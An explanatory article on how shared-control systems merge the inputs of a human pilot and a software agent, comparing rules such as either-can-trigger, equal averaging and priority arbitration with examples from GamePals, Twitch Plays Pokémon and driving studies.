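# Shared control between a person and an AI agent: how their inputs are merged

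## What it means for a person and an agent to share one control

In shared control, a person and a software agent operate the same machine, vehicle or game character, both sending inputs through one set of controls. Power wheelchairs, lane-keeping systems, surgical robots and video games use it, as does teleoperation, the control of a robot or vehicle from a distance. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey of 195 robotics papers by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces the term to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, where engineers designed systems that observed an operator's inputs, inferred the intended task and took suitable action.

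People accept shared control mainly for access, safety or precision. In *Shared Control for Game Accessibility*, Ahmetovic, Manzoni and colleagues (2026) found that it is essential for letting some disabled players play games they otherwise could not, although dependence on a human helper is a key limitation. A smart wheelchair can steer its user away from a collision, and a surgical robot can filter the tremor out of a surgeon's hand movements.

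In each of these cases, the system must merge two sets of inputs into one before anything moves, and much depends on the rule it uses.

### One car, two drivers

Rocket League is a video game in which players use cars to play a kind of football with an oversized ball. Suppose that a player with limited hand movement shares a car with a software agent, and that both can steer and jump. Steering is continuous, with values from -1 (full left) to 1 (full right), while jumping is either on or off. At some moment the player pushes the stick fully left, towards a pad that refills the car's speed boost, while the agent outputs a full right turn towards the ball and a jump. The car can execute only one steering value, and it either jumps or stays on the ground.

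Mascetti, Manzoni and colleagues built GamePals, a software framework for situations of this kind, and tried it with 13 players (*Game Accessibility Through Shared Control for People With Upper-Limb Impairments*, 2026). In their terms, the main player is the pilot, and the person or software assisting that player is the copilot. Shared control is called human cooperation when the copilot is a person and partial automation when the copilot is software. "Partial automation" originally had a narrower meaning. In *Improving Accessibility through Partial Automation*, from the EQUIS laboratory at Queen's University in Canada, it refers to giving an AI partner only the inputs that a player cannot provide. The pilot and copilot are both actors, and a command is the value that an actor sends for one action at one moment.

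Xbox Controller Assist, a commercial product, already lets two people share control by linking two controllers so that they work as one. Xbox's *Gaming that is accessible for all* states that both controllers then have full control. GamePals keeps this arrangement as one option and adds a software copilot, separate button layouts for each person and a choice of rules for merging inputs.

The pilot uses a physical controller, which a separate utility hides from the game so that the game doesn't receive the pilot's raw signal as well as the merged one. The first component of GamePals, the command interpreter, reads the controller's signal and looks up the game action the pilot has mapped to it, so a pilot who has trouble with the left hand can steer with the right stick. It discards signals that don't match an action assigned to the pilot and forwards the rest.

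The copilot's command starts with a plugin that reads the game's memory on every frame, 120 times a second, and extracts the position, rotation and velocity of the ball and the cars, along with the remaining boost fuel and the score. The game agent uses this data to compute its actions every 15 frames, or eight times a second. Mascetti and colleagues used an existing bot, Nexto, which plays the whole game alone, and restricted its output to the actions that the pilot had assigned to it.

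Both input streams go to the command arbitrator. Each command has a value, a confidence level between 0 and 1, and a role (pilot or copilot). For each game action, the arbitrator has a merging policy, a rule that combines the actors' commands into the single command the game executes. The arbitrator applies the policy, translates the result back into the button or stick movement the game expects, and sends it to a virtual controller, an emulated Xbox 360 gamepad. The game receives the same kind of input as it would from a physical controller, so the method requires no change to the game's code.

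In the example, the policy determines what the car does. Mascetti and colleagues let either actor trigger a jump and averaged the steering values, so the car would jump and go straight ahead, a direction neither actor had chosen. A policy that favoured the pilot would turn the car left and keep it on the ground. Neither policy in the study used the confidence levels or the roles, but other policies do.

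### Sharing, trading and advising

Most later definitions of shared control build on a distinction that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew in 1978. Control is shared when the human and computer are active at the same time, and traded when they are active at different times. An aircraft autopilot is a familiar example of traded control, because the crew hands over the task, watches, and takes it back.

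*A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) turned the distinction into a stricter definition. Human and robot must be "interacting congruently in a perception-action cycle", and the task must be one that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. The word "congruently" excludes traded control, in which one party leaves the loop for a while. The reference to a full cycle excludes advice, such as a warning light or a decision aid, which helps a person perceive the situation but does not act on it. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Cimolino and Graham, 2022) illustrates the same boundary with Apple Maps, which can suggest a destination from the driver's calendar but cannot steer the car.

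Cimolino and Graham's definition is looser. It requires a tightly coupled collaboration in which two actors control the same system directly and in real time through a common interface. This includes systems that execute only one actor's command at any moment, some of which Abbink and colleagues would reject. They exclude "gating", where a signal from one party lets the other take over, because they think each party should directly perceive how the other is shaping its intent, without waiting to see how the machine moves. That criterion is hard to apply consistently. Abbink and colleagues accept "input-mixing", in which software blends two commands, as shared control, yet they also observe that mixing hides the software's activity unless the designer adds feedback. The Rocket League pilot, for example, can detect the copilot's steering only from the path of the car.

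Shared and traded control can be hard to distinguish, as a driving simulator study shows. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 drivers overtook traffic in two modes. In haptic shared control, driver and automation both applied torque to the steering wheel, and the driver could feel the automation pushing. In traded control, a driver's torque above 0.2 newton metres cut the automation's authority (how far its commands change what the machine does) to zero. The automation began to regain authority only after the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for more than one second. George and colleagues call this trading, and the two parties do alternate. But neither announces a handover, the driver can act at any moment, and a standing rule settles whose command counts, so the arrangement is very close to a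 merging policy that gives the driver priority.

Usage also varies on whether "shared control" includes cases where the two actors divide the work. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, reserve the term for overlapping authority. They contrast it with their version of the game Lunar Lander, in which one partner fires the main engine and the other the side thrusters. Hagenow and colleagues use the term more broadly. Among their 195 papers, they count 32 that blend inputs, 12 that trade control and 10 with "divisible" control, where person and robot command different outputs; a paper could fall into more than one category. *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* defines shared control as cooperation at the layer of direct control, within a broader human–machine cooperation that extends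 to manoeuvres and goals.

A broad definition of shared control is more useful than a narrow one for comparing merging rules, because it includes more ways of handling simultaneous commands from the person and the agent. One way is to hand the wheel to the driver once a threshold is crossed. Another is to divide the actions between them, so that they never command the same one.

### Four dimensions, and where they run out

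Cimolino and Graham wanted to help designers in different fields compare their systems. They searched databases and conference proceedings in several rounds, adding keywords as they found them, and chose 55 systems from more than 160 candidates. The systems came from six domains: games, semi-autonomous driving, creativity support, mobility assistance, telerobotics and surgery. They then noted similarities and differences among the systems, at first informally and subjectively by their own account, and split or merged categories until four dimensions remained.

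The AI's role describes which tasks the software and the person each perform, and when. The software may support the person's own tasks, take on tasks the person delegates, perform tasks the person can take over, do both of the previous two, or perform tasks the person never does. Cimolino and Graham call the last role complementary. Their example is Origin, a woodworking router whose user moves the frame across the wood while the software moves the cutting tool inside the frame.

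A shared-control system is unsupervised when neither actor has the job of correcting or overruling the other. The term is unrelated to unsupervised machine learning. EMS Air Guitar, for example, electrically stimulates a user's arm muscles so that the arm strums an imaginary guitar. It is unsupervised because it has no sensors and cannot react to anything the user does, and the user has no duty to correct it. Mascetti and colleagues also apply the term to their Rocket League study.

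Influence concerns whether one actor's choices depend on the other's. In one digital airbrush, the trigger pushes back when the painter presses it over an area that already has paint. The painter and the software are codependent because each reacts to what the other is doing. In other systems, only one side reacts, or neither does. Neither reacts in the Rocket League copilot example, although GamePals could also send the pilot's commands to the copilot.

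Mediation, the dimension closest to merging, concerns how two commands become one. A system either combines the commands or selects one of them. One lane-keeping assistant uses selection, ignoring the driver's steering when it might violate the assistant's limits on stability or lane position.

Cimolino and Graham classify 42 of the 55 systems as combining commands and 13 as selecting one. Four of the nine driving systems select a command, but none of the eight surgical systems does. This fits surgery, where the surgeon has final authority and robots refine a movement without replacing it. Cimolino and Graham picked the designs for their novelty, so these figures don't show how common each kind is in use.

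They also hide the differences that matter most when two actors disagree. "Combined" includes a power wheelchair that resolves conflict by executing the average of the user's signal and the path planner's. It also includes lane-keeping assistants in which the driver and a motor turn the same steering wheel, and the driver can prevail by pushing harder. In Alienated, a version of Space Invaders that is also classed as "combined", the player moves the ship and the software fires the laser, so they never issue rival commands for the same action. All ten systems with a complementary role are classed as "combined", including several in which no inputs are merged.

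The taxonomy's complementary role describes a division of tasks, so it covers the case where each action belongs to a different player, and Alienated is a clear instance. But it has no value for this case under mediation. Mascetti and colleagues go further and write that the taxonomy leaves the case out, which overstates the gap.

The label "selected" has a similar problem, because it does not show who can overrule whom. It applies to Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot because the driver can take over from the software, and to the lane-keeping assistant because the software can disregard the driver. Cimolino and Graham record this difference under supervision, where the driver oversees Autopilot and the lane-keeping software oversees the driver. They also classify whole systems, whereas merging happens action by action. For example, a GamePals car can average the two actors' steering and still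 let either one trigger the jump.

### Five rules to compare

A finer division is based on the command that reaches the machine. The table lists four merging policies and strict separation, which makes merging unnecessary.

| Rule | What the machine executes | Cimolino and Graham's mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive triggering | An on/off action, if at least one actor asks for it | Combined |
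| Equal averaging | The plain mean of the commands | Combined |
| Weighted blending | A weighted mean, often with the agent's weight rising with its confidence | Combined |
| Priority arbitration | One actor's command alone, chosen by role, threshold or safety check | Selected |
| Strict separation | The command of the one actor to whom the action belongs | Combined |

Robotics papers often use "arbitration" for the weight in a blend, or for the combining rule in general, and the command arbitrator in GamePals likewise runs whatever policy its user configures. "Priority arbitration" is narrower and means that only one of the two commands goes through. Haptic shared control has no row of its own because the two torques add up physically on the wheel, with the driver's muscles as part of the mechanism. It is still a useful comparison because the driver can feel a disagreement that a software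 average would hide.

In practice, the rules differ in whose intent prevails when the commands conflict. They also differ in how well the actors coordinate over minutes of play or driving, particularly in how often they fall into collaboration confusion, losing track of which actor did what, or why. Finally, they differ in how much control the person feels. Psychologists call this feeling of causing an action and its outcome the sense of agency.

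A person can feel in control of a movement that a machine triggered. Cimolino and Graham describe a device that stimulates a person's forearm so that the hand closes on a falling ruler faster than unaided reflexes allow. If the device fires before the person has noticed the ruler falling, the catch may not feel like their own. The device's designers therefore delay the stimulation, giving up some speed so that the person still feels in control.

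## Letting either actor trigger an action

Disjunctive triggering is the simplest of the five rules, and it works only for actions that are either on or off. GamePals uses it for jumping, boosting and the handbrake. Mascetti and colleagues define the output as 1 if at least one of the actors' commands for an action is non-zero, and 0 otherwise. With one pilot and one agent, this is the logical OR of two buttons. The table compares it with the opposite rule, which executes an action only if both actors ask for it.

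| Pilot | Agent | Either triggers | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | off |
| on | off | on | off |
| off | on | on | off |
| on | on | on | on |

The formula has no threshold, so any nonzero value counts as a full press. If the agent sent a jump probability of 0.01 as its command, the car would jump. The agent therefore has to send a definite yes or no.

### Why it makes a good default

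When either actor can trigger an action, a pilot who presses jump gets a jump even if the agent would have stayed on the ground. This rule needs no model of what the pilot wants and no estimate of confidence, and it works for any number of actors. It also suits a common reason for having a copilot. Some pilots can see when to jump but cannot press in time, so the agent presses for them.

Xbox Controller Assist is a commercial example that gives two linked controllers full control of one game. Microsoft launched it as Copilot and, according to its *Making Technology More Accessible*, intended it for players who benefit from another person's help, families, and players who need an unusual set-up. Sony offers a similar feature, although the assisting controller has no haptic feedback, according to PlayStation's *How to use a second controller for assistance on PS5 consoles*. Mascetti and colleagues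 say they copied their merging policies from Controller Assist, where two sticks pushed in opposite directions cancel out.

Xbox's *Accessibility in games* also recommends the feature to a single player with several controllers. The rule has no real drawback here, because someone who presses one controller by hand and another by foot has nobody else to overrule. Two people can disagree, but they can also talk, and Mascetti and colleagues note that they typically agree on who does what before they start. The pilot in GamePals, however, could not talk to the software copilot.

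### More hits, more false alarms

Suppose the pilot presses jump at 70% of the right moments and the agent at 80%, and their errors are independent. The car fails to jump at a right moment only if both miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time, so it jumps at the other 94%.

Wrong presses combine in the same way. If the pilot jumps at 5% of the wrong moments and the agent at 10%, the car stays on the ground only when both hold back, which happens at 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of those moments, so it jumps at the other 14.5%. If the rule requires both presses, the car jumps at only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of the wrong moments, but also at only 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the right ones.

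Moments when acting would be wrong usually outnumber moments when it would be right, so false alarms are more serious than they look as percentages. The next table assumes a match with 20 moments that call for a jump and 200 when jumping would be a mistake.

| Who can trigger a jump | Useful jumps (of 20) | Needless jumps (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 14 | 10 |
| Agent alone | 16 | 20 |
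| Either | 18.8 | 29 |
| Both together | 11.2 | 1 |

Letting either actor trigger the jump adds 4.8 useful jumps and 19 needless ones compared with the pilot alone. This is worthwhile only if missing a useful jump is at least about four times as harmful as making a needless one, which may well be true in front of an open goal but probably isn't in midfield.

Real errors are rarely independent. If both actors miss the same fast bounces, together they could catch as few as 80% of the right moments, the same as the agent alone. If each covers the other's weak spots, they could catch 100%. GamePals gives some reason to expect complementary strengths, because its agent jumped for balls outside the camera view. The false alarm rate depends much less on how the errors overlap. It can only range from 10% to 15%, so 14.5% is already close to the worst case. It does grow with the number of actors.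 Ten independent actors who each press at 5% of the wrong moments would together trigger the action at 40% of them.

### No veto

Under this rule, either actor can trigger an action, and neither can stop the other from triggering it. The more active actor therefore has more control, even though the rule treats both alike. If an agent pressed the jump button constantly, the pilot's use of that button would have no effect.

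In one GamePals session, the software copilot used the shared jump 72 times and the human pilot used it 4 times. The pilot thought the copilot used the jump badly and would have preferred to control it alone. This evidence is limited because only two of the 13 players shared an on/off action with the copilot. Both shared the jump, so the study did not test a shared boost or handbrake.

The lack of a veto matters little when the next press can correct a mistake, but it matters much more when the action is irreversible or uses something up. A car that has left the ground can't drive until it lands. If the agent uses up the boost fuel crossing an empty midfield, the pilot's later press still reaches the game but does nothing. The same can happen with ammunition in a shooting game.

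Held and tapped buttons also behave differently. Boosting lasts as long as the button is down, so the car stops boosting only when both actors have let go. If the pilot releases the button to save fuel, the car keeps burning it while the agent is still pressing. A jump starts when the button goes from up to down, so the game doesn't register the pilot's tap if the agent is already holding the button. This can easily happen in GamePals, which repeats the agent's last command until the next decision, so each of the agent's presses lasts at least an eighth of a second. If the pilot taps just after the agent's press has ended, the game registers two presses. In Rocket League, a second press in mid-air makes the car jump again or flip.

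### Twitch Plays Pokémon

In February 2014 an anonymous developer streamed the game Pokémon Red on Twitch and set up a bot that turned commands typed in the chat into button presses, letting about a million people control the same character. Players later called this original mode "anarchy", to distinguish it from a voting mode called "democracy".

Anarchy in principle passed every command to the game, but the game ignored any that arrived while the character was finishing an action, and according to *Twitch Plays Pokemon, Machine Learns Twitch* (2019) the bot skipped many commands to clear its queue. This was close to a lottery in which a command's chances depended on how many people were typing it. Anarchy still had the two defining features of disjunctive triggering: any player could cause an action, and none could block one.

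The crowd took 17 days to finish a game that takes one player 26 hours on average. Aleta and Moreno (2019), in *The dynamics of collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game*, examined a short stretch where the character had to walk along the top of a ledge. The hardest part required only the command "right", but a single "down" dropped the character off the ledge and sent it back to the start of the path. The crowd needed more than 15 hours to cross the area, which one player can cross in under two minutes. Depending on the cutoff they used, Aleta and Moreno counted between 1% and 7% of the most active players as likely saboteurs because they sent "down" so often.

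Delay as well as sabotage held the crowd back. The stream ran 20 to 30 seconds behind the chat, so everyone was reacting to an old position. Aleta and Moreno simulated a crowd in which every player sent the ideal command for where the character had been 25 seconds earlier, and the character looped forever. Random commands broke the loop, and the simulated crowd got through fastest when about 40% of its members sent them. An agent that reads the game's memory has no such lag, so the 15 hours are a poor guide to how a person and an agent would do, although one "down" that can't be blocked would hurt them too.

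Duplicate presses can do harm even when everybody means well. Chen (2014), in *A Crude Analysis of Twitch Plays Pokemon*, modelled anarchy with expert players who each take ten seconds on average to choose a move, are right 99% of the time and see the result after a delay of 0.15 seconds. A second press during that delay turns a correct move into a wrong one. If each of N players presses at rate λ and the delay is T, the chance that nobody else presses during the delay is e^(−λ(N−1)T).

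With two players that chance is 98.5%, and Chen's formula gives an expected playing time of just over half that of one player, because whoever works out the next move first makes it for both. The time falls about sevenfold by 19 players and then rises again, and with more than 46 players a win is no longer certain. These figures depend heavily on the delay. The same formula fails for as few as two players when the delay is the real 25 seconds instead of 0.15. But the real crowd finished the game, which suggests that Chen's assumption overstates the harm done by duplicates, since the game ignored many of them.

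On the sixth day, after the crowd had spent almost 24 hours on one puzzle, the developer replaced anarchy with voting. The bot counted commands for a few seconds and executed only the most popular one. Players protested by sending "start9", which repeatedly opened and closed the menu, and stalled the game for more than eight minutes. The developer withdrew the change, then two hours later let players vote on the mode itself. The voting mode, called democracy, began when its share of those votes passed 75%, and anarchy returned when the share fell below 25%; the developer later raised the thresholds to 80% and 50%. Even with voting available, the crowd took more than 40 hours in total to finish the puzzle.

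Most of the remaining game took place under anarchy, although 54% of the nearly 400,000 people who voted on the mode voted only for democracy. Another 28% voted only for anarchy, and 18% voted for each at least once. Democracy needed a large majority to begin, and once it did, its supporters tended to stop voting and start playing, which let the anarchists switch the game back to anarchy. Aleta and Moreno suggest that some players liked anarchy because the game was always responding to somebody, while voting made everyone wait.

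The main exception was the safari zone, where the character has a limited number of steps. The crowd put up with democracy for much longer there. This fits the earlier point about boost fuel. People seem readier to accept a slower rule when each mistake uses up something they can't get back.

### Repairing the rule

A cooldown, which ignores further presses for a short time after the first, prevents accidental double jumps and limits how often a busy agent can act. If it applies to both actors, though, a bad press by the agent can block a good one by the pilot. Applying the cooldown only to the agent is safer.

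A cancel button lets the pilot veto the agent's presses. While the pilot holds it, the system ignores those presses but still executes the pilot's own. This works well for boosting, which the pilot can cut short, but it cannot stop a jump that has already begun. Xbox's game accessibility guideline *XAG 107* recommends that taps and clicks take effect on release, so that the player can still cancel them. It makes an exception for actions that have to happen at once, such as firing a weapon, and a jump in Rocket League is similar. The cancel button also adds a control, which is a drawback for a pilot who wanted a copilot in order to have fewer controls to operate.

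Voting is harder to adapt to two actors. Lesniak and Maistro (2022), in *Crowdsourcing Controller*, built a jumping game in which several players control one dinosaur. Their system groups presses that arrive close together into a single command, which removes most duplicates but adds a short delay. Not pressing counts as a vote against jumping. In tests with simulated players and nine real ones, this grouping kept the dinosaur alive for longer than fixed time windows did. But with only two actors, one press against one abstention is a tie, which Lesniak and Maistro break by a preset order. Voting then reduces to disjunctive triggering if the order favours jumping, or to requiring both presses if it favours staying on the ground. Their system also learns which players are reliable from how often they side with the majority, but a tie between two players has no majority to learn from.

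Requiring both actors to press gives each a veto, but it removes the help many players wanted. A pilot who cannot press in time will miss the jump no matter how good the agent is. XAG 107 advises developers to avoid simultaneous presses for similar reasons, so a system that requires both presses should at least let the second come a little later.

The rule makes more sense for decisions that are slow, rare and consequential, such as selling an item or overwriting a saved game. Xbox's *XAG 115 error messages* warns that accidental presses may be more common among players who use adaptive hardware, and recommends letting players review, confirm or undo such actions. It cites the game Fallout 76, which asks for two confirmations before a purchase from a merchant. If either actor can trigger the confirm button, the agent could give both confirmations, so the second protects the pilot only if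 it has to come from the pilot's own controller.

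## Averaging the two inputs with equal weight

Steering needs a different rule, because two actors can both want to turn and still disagree about how far. Equal averaging gives each of them half the say. If h is the person's command and a is the agent's, the machine executes

u = (h + a)/2

GamePals averages the pilot's and the agent's inputs equally for steering, acceleration and braking. If the pilot steers fully left (-1) and the agent steers halfway right (0.5), the car turns gently left, at -0.25. The commercial racing game Trackmania Turbo has a mode that averages the steering of two players driving one car.

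The rule treats both actors alike and doesn't require estimating the pilot's goal or the agent's reliability. It also responds smoothly, since moving one stick by 0.1 changes the steering by 0.05 and there is no threshold at which control passes abruptly from one actor to the other. This is useful with an agent like the one in GamePals, which could swing from full left to full right between two decisions, because averaging halves the effect of that swing on the steering.

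*Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people also use averages to merge paper reviews, proposed tax rates and expert estimates of engineering risk, and that simple averages of economic forecasts often do better than more complex methods. The mean also minimizes the total squared distance to the two commands, which makes it a fair compromise if both are sincere.

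### When errors cancel

Suppose there is one right steering value at a given moment, and both actors aim for it but miss by random amounts. Their errors are independent, and neither actor leans left or right on average. Write σ_b² for the better actor's error variance (the average squared error) and σ_w² for the worse actor's. The variances of independent errors add, and halving a quantity divides its variance by four, so the error variance of the merged command is

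(σ_b² + σ_w²)/4

The merged command beats the better actor if this is less than σ_b², which simplifies to

σ_w² < 3σ_b²

Averaging beats the better actor alone only if the worse actor's error variance is less than three times the better actor's. In terms of typical error (the standard deviation), the limit is about 1.73 times.

If the better actor has a typical error of 0.10 and the other has a typical error of 0.15, their variances are 0.0100 and 0.0225, a ratio of 2.25. The average of their inputs then has a typical error of 0.09, slightly better than either actor alone. If the other actor's typical error is 0.25 instead, the ratio is 6.25 and the average has a typical error of 0.13, so the better actor would steer more accurately alone.

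Under the same assumptions, the average always beats the worse actor, because its variance is at most half of the worse actor's. The GamePals agent plays at a superhuman level, so when it and the pilot want the same thing, the average should usually steer better than the pilot and worse than the agent. That may suit a pilot who wants help without giving up control.

Averaging is less useful when the two actors' errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, perhaps because both actors misjudge the same awkward bounce, the limit on the variance ratio falls from 3 to about 1.7. A constant bias doesn't cancel unless the other actor is biased in the opposite direction. If the pilot always pulls the stick 0.2 too far left, the average is still 0.1 too far left.

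Adding actors helps when inputs are averaged, whereas it makes disjunctive triggering worse. With ten equally skilled actors and independent errors, the error variance of the average is a tenth of one actor's. Some early group experiments went well, although not all of them used a plain mean. *Tele-Direction* describes Cinematrix, in which audiences held up coloured paddles and quickly learned to move a cursor through a complex maze together. *Introducing Shared Character Control to Existing Video Games* (Loparev, Lasecki and colleagues, 2014) recounts an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues in which several people used computer mice to guide a robot arm through a maze. The system averaged the forces they requested, and they finished faster together than alone.

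Everyone in a maze wants to reach the same exit, but the Rocket League pilot is heading for the boost pad while the agent is heading for the ball, and neither command is an error. Averaging their commands can be like averaging a swerve to the left of an obstacle with a swerve to the right, which leads straight into it.

### Adding instead of averaging

A closely related rule adds the two commands and limits the total to between -1 and 1, as Airbus aircraft do when both pilots move their sidesticks at once. People easily confuse it with averaging because full inputs in opposite directions cancel under both rules. When one actor is idle, however, averaging halves the other's command, while adding leaves it unchanged.

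| Pilot | Agent | Sum with a cap | Average, idle counted as 0 | Average, idle ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | idle | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | -0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Until it reaches the cap, the sum is twice the average that counts idle inputs. Summing suits actors who each supply part of a movement, like two people pushing a car, while averaging suits actors who each estimate the whole movement. If both want a right turn of 0.4, the sum turns the car twice as sharply as either intended.

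The GamePals paper is inconsistent about whether the two players' steering is summed or averaged. Mascetti and colleagues took their policies from Xbox Controller Assist, which they describe as summing the inputs, but in their appendix they define their own policy as an average. Their example of two players steering in opposite directions fits either rule. They also don't say whether an idle stick counts as a zero. If it does, a pilot whose human copilot lets go of the stick can turn only half as sharply as before. Xbox promises full control for both controllers, which fits a sum, or an average that ignores idle sticks, better than an average that counts them, but it gives no formula.

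Ignoring idle inputs also causes problems. A steering value of 0 can mean that nobody is touching the stick or that somebody wants to go straight, and the system can't tell which from the number alone. An agent that deliberately steers straight should count. Dropping every zero can also make the steering jump after a tiny change in input, which ordinary averaging wouldn't do. If the pilot holds the stick fully right, the merged steering is 1 while the agent is at exactly 0, but falls to 0.505 when the agent moves to 0.01.

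Pedals add another problem because their values run from 0 to 1. If the pilot accelerates fully while the agent brakes fully, and zeros are counted as inputs, averaging each action separately sends the game half acceleration and half braking at the same time. To make the two cancel, a designer has to put them on one scale, from full braking to full acceleration, before averaging.

### What one actor can still reach

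If the agent's command is a, the person can obtain only outputs between (a - 1)/2 and (a + 1)/2. For example, if the agent's command is -0.2, the outputs range from -0.6 to 0.4. This always covers half of the steering range, and the agent's command determines which half. If the agent steers fully right, the person can straighten the car but cannot turn it left.

To get an output u, the pilot has to send 2u - a, where a is the agent's input. With the agent at -0.2, a right turn of 0.3 takes an input of 0.8, and a right turn of 0.5 would take 1.2, which is beyond the stick's range. The pilot can always cancel the agent's steering by pushing equally in the opposite direction. This is a kind of veto, which disjunctive triggering lacks, but it requires continuous effort. It also fails for acceleration, because a pedal has no negative values. If the agent accelerates fully, the car gets at least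 half acceleration whatever the pilot does with that pedal.

These limits are tighter for many of the people shared control is meant to help. A pilot who can move the stick only halfway in either direction can produce outputs only from -0.35 to 0.15 when the agent's input is -0.2. Rescaling the stick so that a half push counts as a full one restores the normal range but makes small movements harder to control.

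Adding the two inputs instead of averaging them gives the pilot a wider range of steering. With the agent at -0.2, the pilot can reach any value from -1 to 0.8. But if the agent steers fully right, the pilot still can't steer left of straight ahead.

### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

Suppose the pilot wants a steering value of 0.3 and the agent is set to achieve -0.2. If both send those values, the car steers at their average, 0.05. The pilot can get 0.3 by pushing to 0.8. The agent would then need to send -1.2 to get -0.2, but the stick stops at -1, so it sends -1 and the car steers at -0.1. The pilot responds by pushing to 1, and the car drives straight ahead. Both inputs are now at their limits, even though both preferences were mild, and neither the pilot nor the agent can get closer to the steering value it wants by changing only its own input.

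Li and colleagues prove that this holds beyond these particular numbers. When every actor has a different target and tries only to bring the result close to it, all but at most one end up at the limit. The proof covers unequal weights as well as plain means. This happens even if the actors don't know each other's targets, as long as they take turns adjusting to what the others are currently sending.

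The possible exception is an actor who gets exactly what it wants. If the pilot wants 0.3 and the agent wants 0.6, the agent goes to 1 and the pilot settles at -0.4, which averages to 0.3. The pilot gets the gentler right turn it wanted, but has to steer left to get it. A third actor inferring the pilot's intention from the stick would get the direction wrong.

People learn to exaggerate, at least when the advantage is easy to see. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021), groups of five divided a fixed budget among three public projects. When the votes were averaged, participants largely voted for extremes if the best strategy was easy to identify, and did so less reliably if it was hard to work out. Steering has only one dimension, and the driver sees the result almost at once, so the advantage of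 exaggerating should be easier to discover than in a budget vote. But the participants voted in separate rounds and had no car to keep on course, so the experiment cannot show how quickly drivers would learn this.

A software agent may behave the same way without any strategy. If the GamePals agent steers right towards the ball and the pilot's input holds the car straight, the ball is still to the right at the next decision, so the agent is likely to keep steering right or turn harder. The pilot, feeling the car respond too little, may also push harder.

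Voting theorists often recommend the median instead of the mean, because exaggerating a vote doesn't move the median any closer to what the voter wants. The median of two numbers is usually defined as their average, but adding a fixed third vote at zero, known as a phantom, avoids this problem. The machine then executes the middle value of h, a and 0. If the actors steer in opposite directions, the car goes straight, and if they steer the same way, it follows the gentler command. Neither actor has a reason to exaggerate. But both must now steer the same way for the car to turn, just as both must press the button under the rule that executes a jump only if they agree. If the agent chooses -0.2, the pilot can only steer the car between -0.2 and 0.

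### When both correct the same mistake

Two actors with the same goal can still overcorrect when their inputs are averaged. Suppose the car should steer at 0.2, both sticks are at 0, and each actor tries to fix the whole error alone. Averaging halves each input, so both actors move their sticks to 0.4, and the car steers at 0.4, twice what was needed. If both then correct the overshoot in the same way, they return to 0, and the steering swings between 0 and 0.4 indefinitely.

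If each actor corrects a fraction k of the error, the error after one round is (1 - 2k) times its previous value. If k is one half, they hit the target in one round. If k is three quarters, they overshoot, but each error is half the size of the last, so the swings die out. People who share a control can learn to correct only part of the error, and a designer can build this into the agent. Training an agent to drive alone doesn't teach it to leave half the correction to someone else.

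In practice, the pilot and the agent rarely act at exactly the same moment. The GamePals agent decides every 125 milliseconds, which is faster than a person can see and respond to a change. The agent therefore probably corrects first, and the pilot's correction, planned for the old position, is added to it. If the pilot also tries to fix the whole error, this delay makes overshooting more likely than in the simple calculation.

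### Pairs and groups who shared one control

The most direct test of equal averaging is *Joint control of visually guided actions involves concordant increases* (Painter, Kim and colleagues, 2021), in which 20 pairs of people used game controllers to guide a cursor to a target. A partition separated the partners, and they could not talk. Each person moved their own cursor in solo trials. In joint trials, the pair shared one cursor, which followed the mean of their inputs and moved only while both were pushing.

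| | Weaker partner alone | Stronger partner alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate trials | 64.6% | 79.3% | 79.2% |
| Time to start moving | 483 ms | 420 ms | 505 ms |
| Time from start to target | 782 ms | 587 ms | 641 ms |

Sharing the cursor raised the weaker partner's accuracy to the stronger partner's level, but no higher. It also made pairs slower to start than either partner alone. Some of this delay probably comes from the extra rule that both partners had to push before the cursor would move, so it could not start until the second one reacted. With an ordinary average, the cursor would have started moving at half strength as soon as the first partner pushed.

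Partners changed their inputs when they shared a cursor, apparently adapting as they watched it move. The calculation with independent errors leaves this adaptation out. On solo trials, Painter and colleagues also calculated where a joint cursor would have gone, without showing it, and on joint trials they did the same for the two solo cursors. Visible cursors were accurate on 74% of trials, and hidden ones on only 12%. Partners' stopping times were also more closely related on joint trials (a correlation of 0.48) than on solo trials (0.06), but their starting times were not.

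Painter and colleagues measured performance and brain activity, but not how much control each partner felt. Other researchers have studied this by having two people move one virtual body.

Loparev and colleagues built WeGame, which lets several people control one character in an existing single-player game. In a first study, 24 people in groups of four played the shooter Half-Life 2 under several rules. Three rules passed control around automatically every 10 or 30 seconds. A fourth, called Multi, forwarded everybody's input as a single stream, sampled every tenth of a second. Multi does not take a mean, though it is sometimes grouped with averaging because everyone plays at once. Six of the 24 players said, without being asked, that they would have liked to divide the controls, for example with one player moving and another aiming.

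In a second study, Loparev and colleagues added a rule called Legion Leader. It compares each player's inputs with the group's, raises the weight of players who agree with the others, and gives sole control to the player with the highest weight until another player's weight exceeds it. Twenty-six people in groups of three or four played a puzzle game and an action game in five-minute blocks. They rated Legion Leader significantly higher than Multi in both games, and Loparev and colleagues suspect that conflicting inputs made the character move erratically under Multi. This is evidence against forwarding every input, but it doesn't show how well a true average would have worked. Legion Leader would also be of little use to one pilot and one agent, because there is no majority for either to agree with.

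Shairit was designed to compare such rules more systematically. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *What does Twitch Play?*, Philipp Sykownik developed it for a master's thesis on shared control. Four players roll one sphere through 13 levels, collecting orbs and avoiding deadly cubes. Two of the four modes pass control from player to player every five seconds, while the other two let everyone steer at once.

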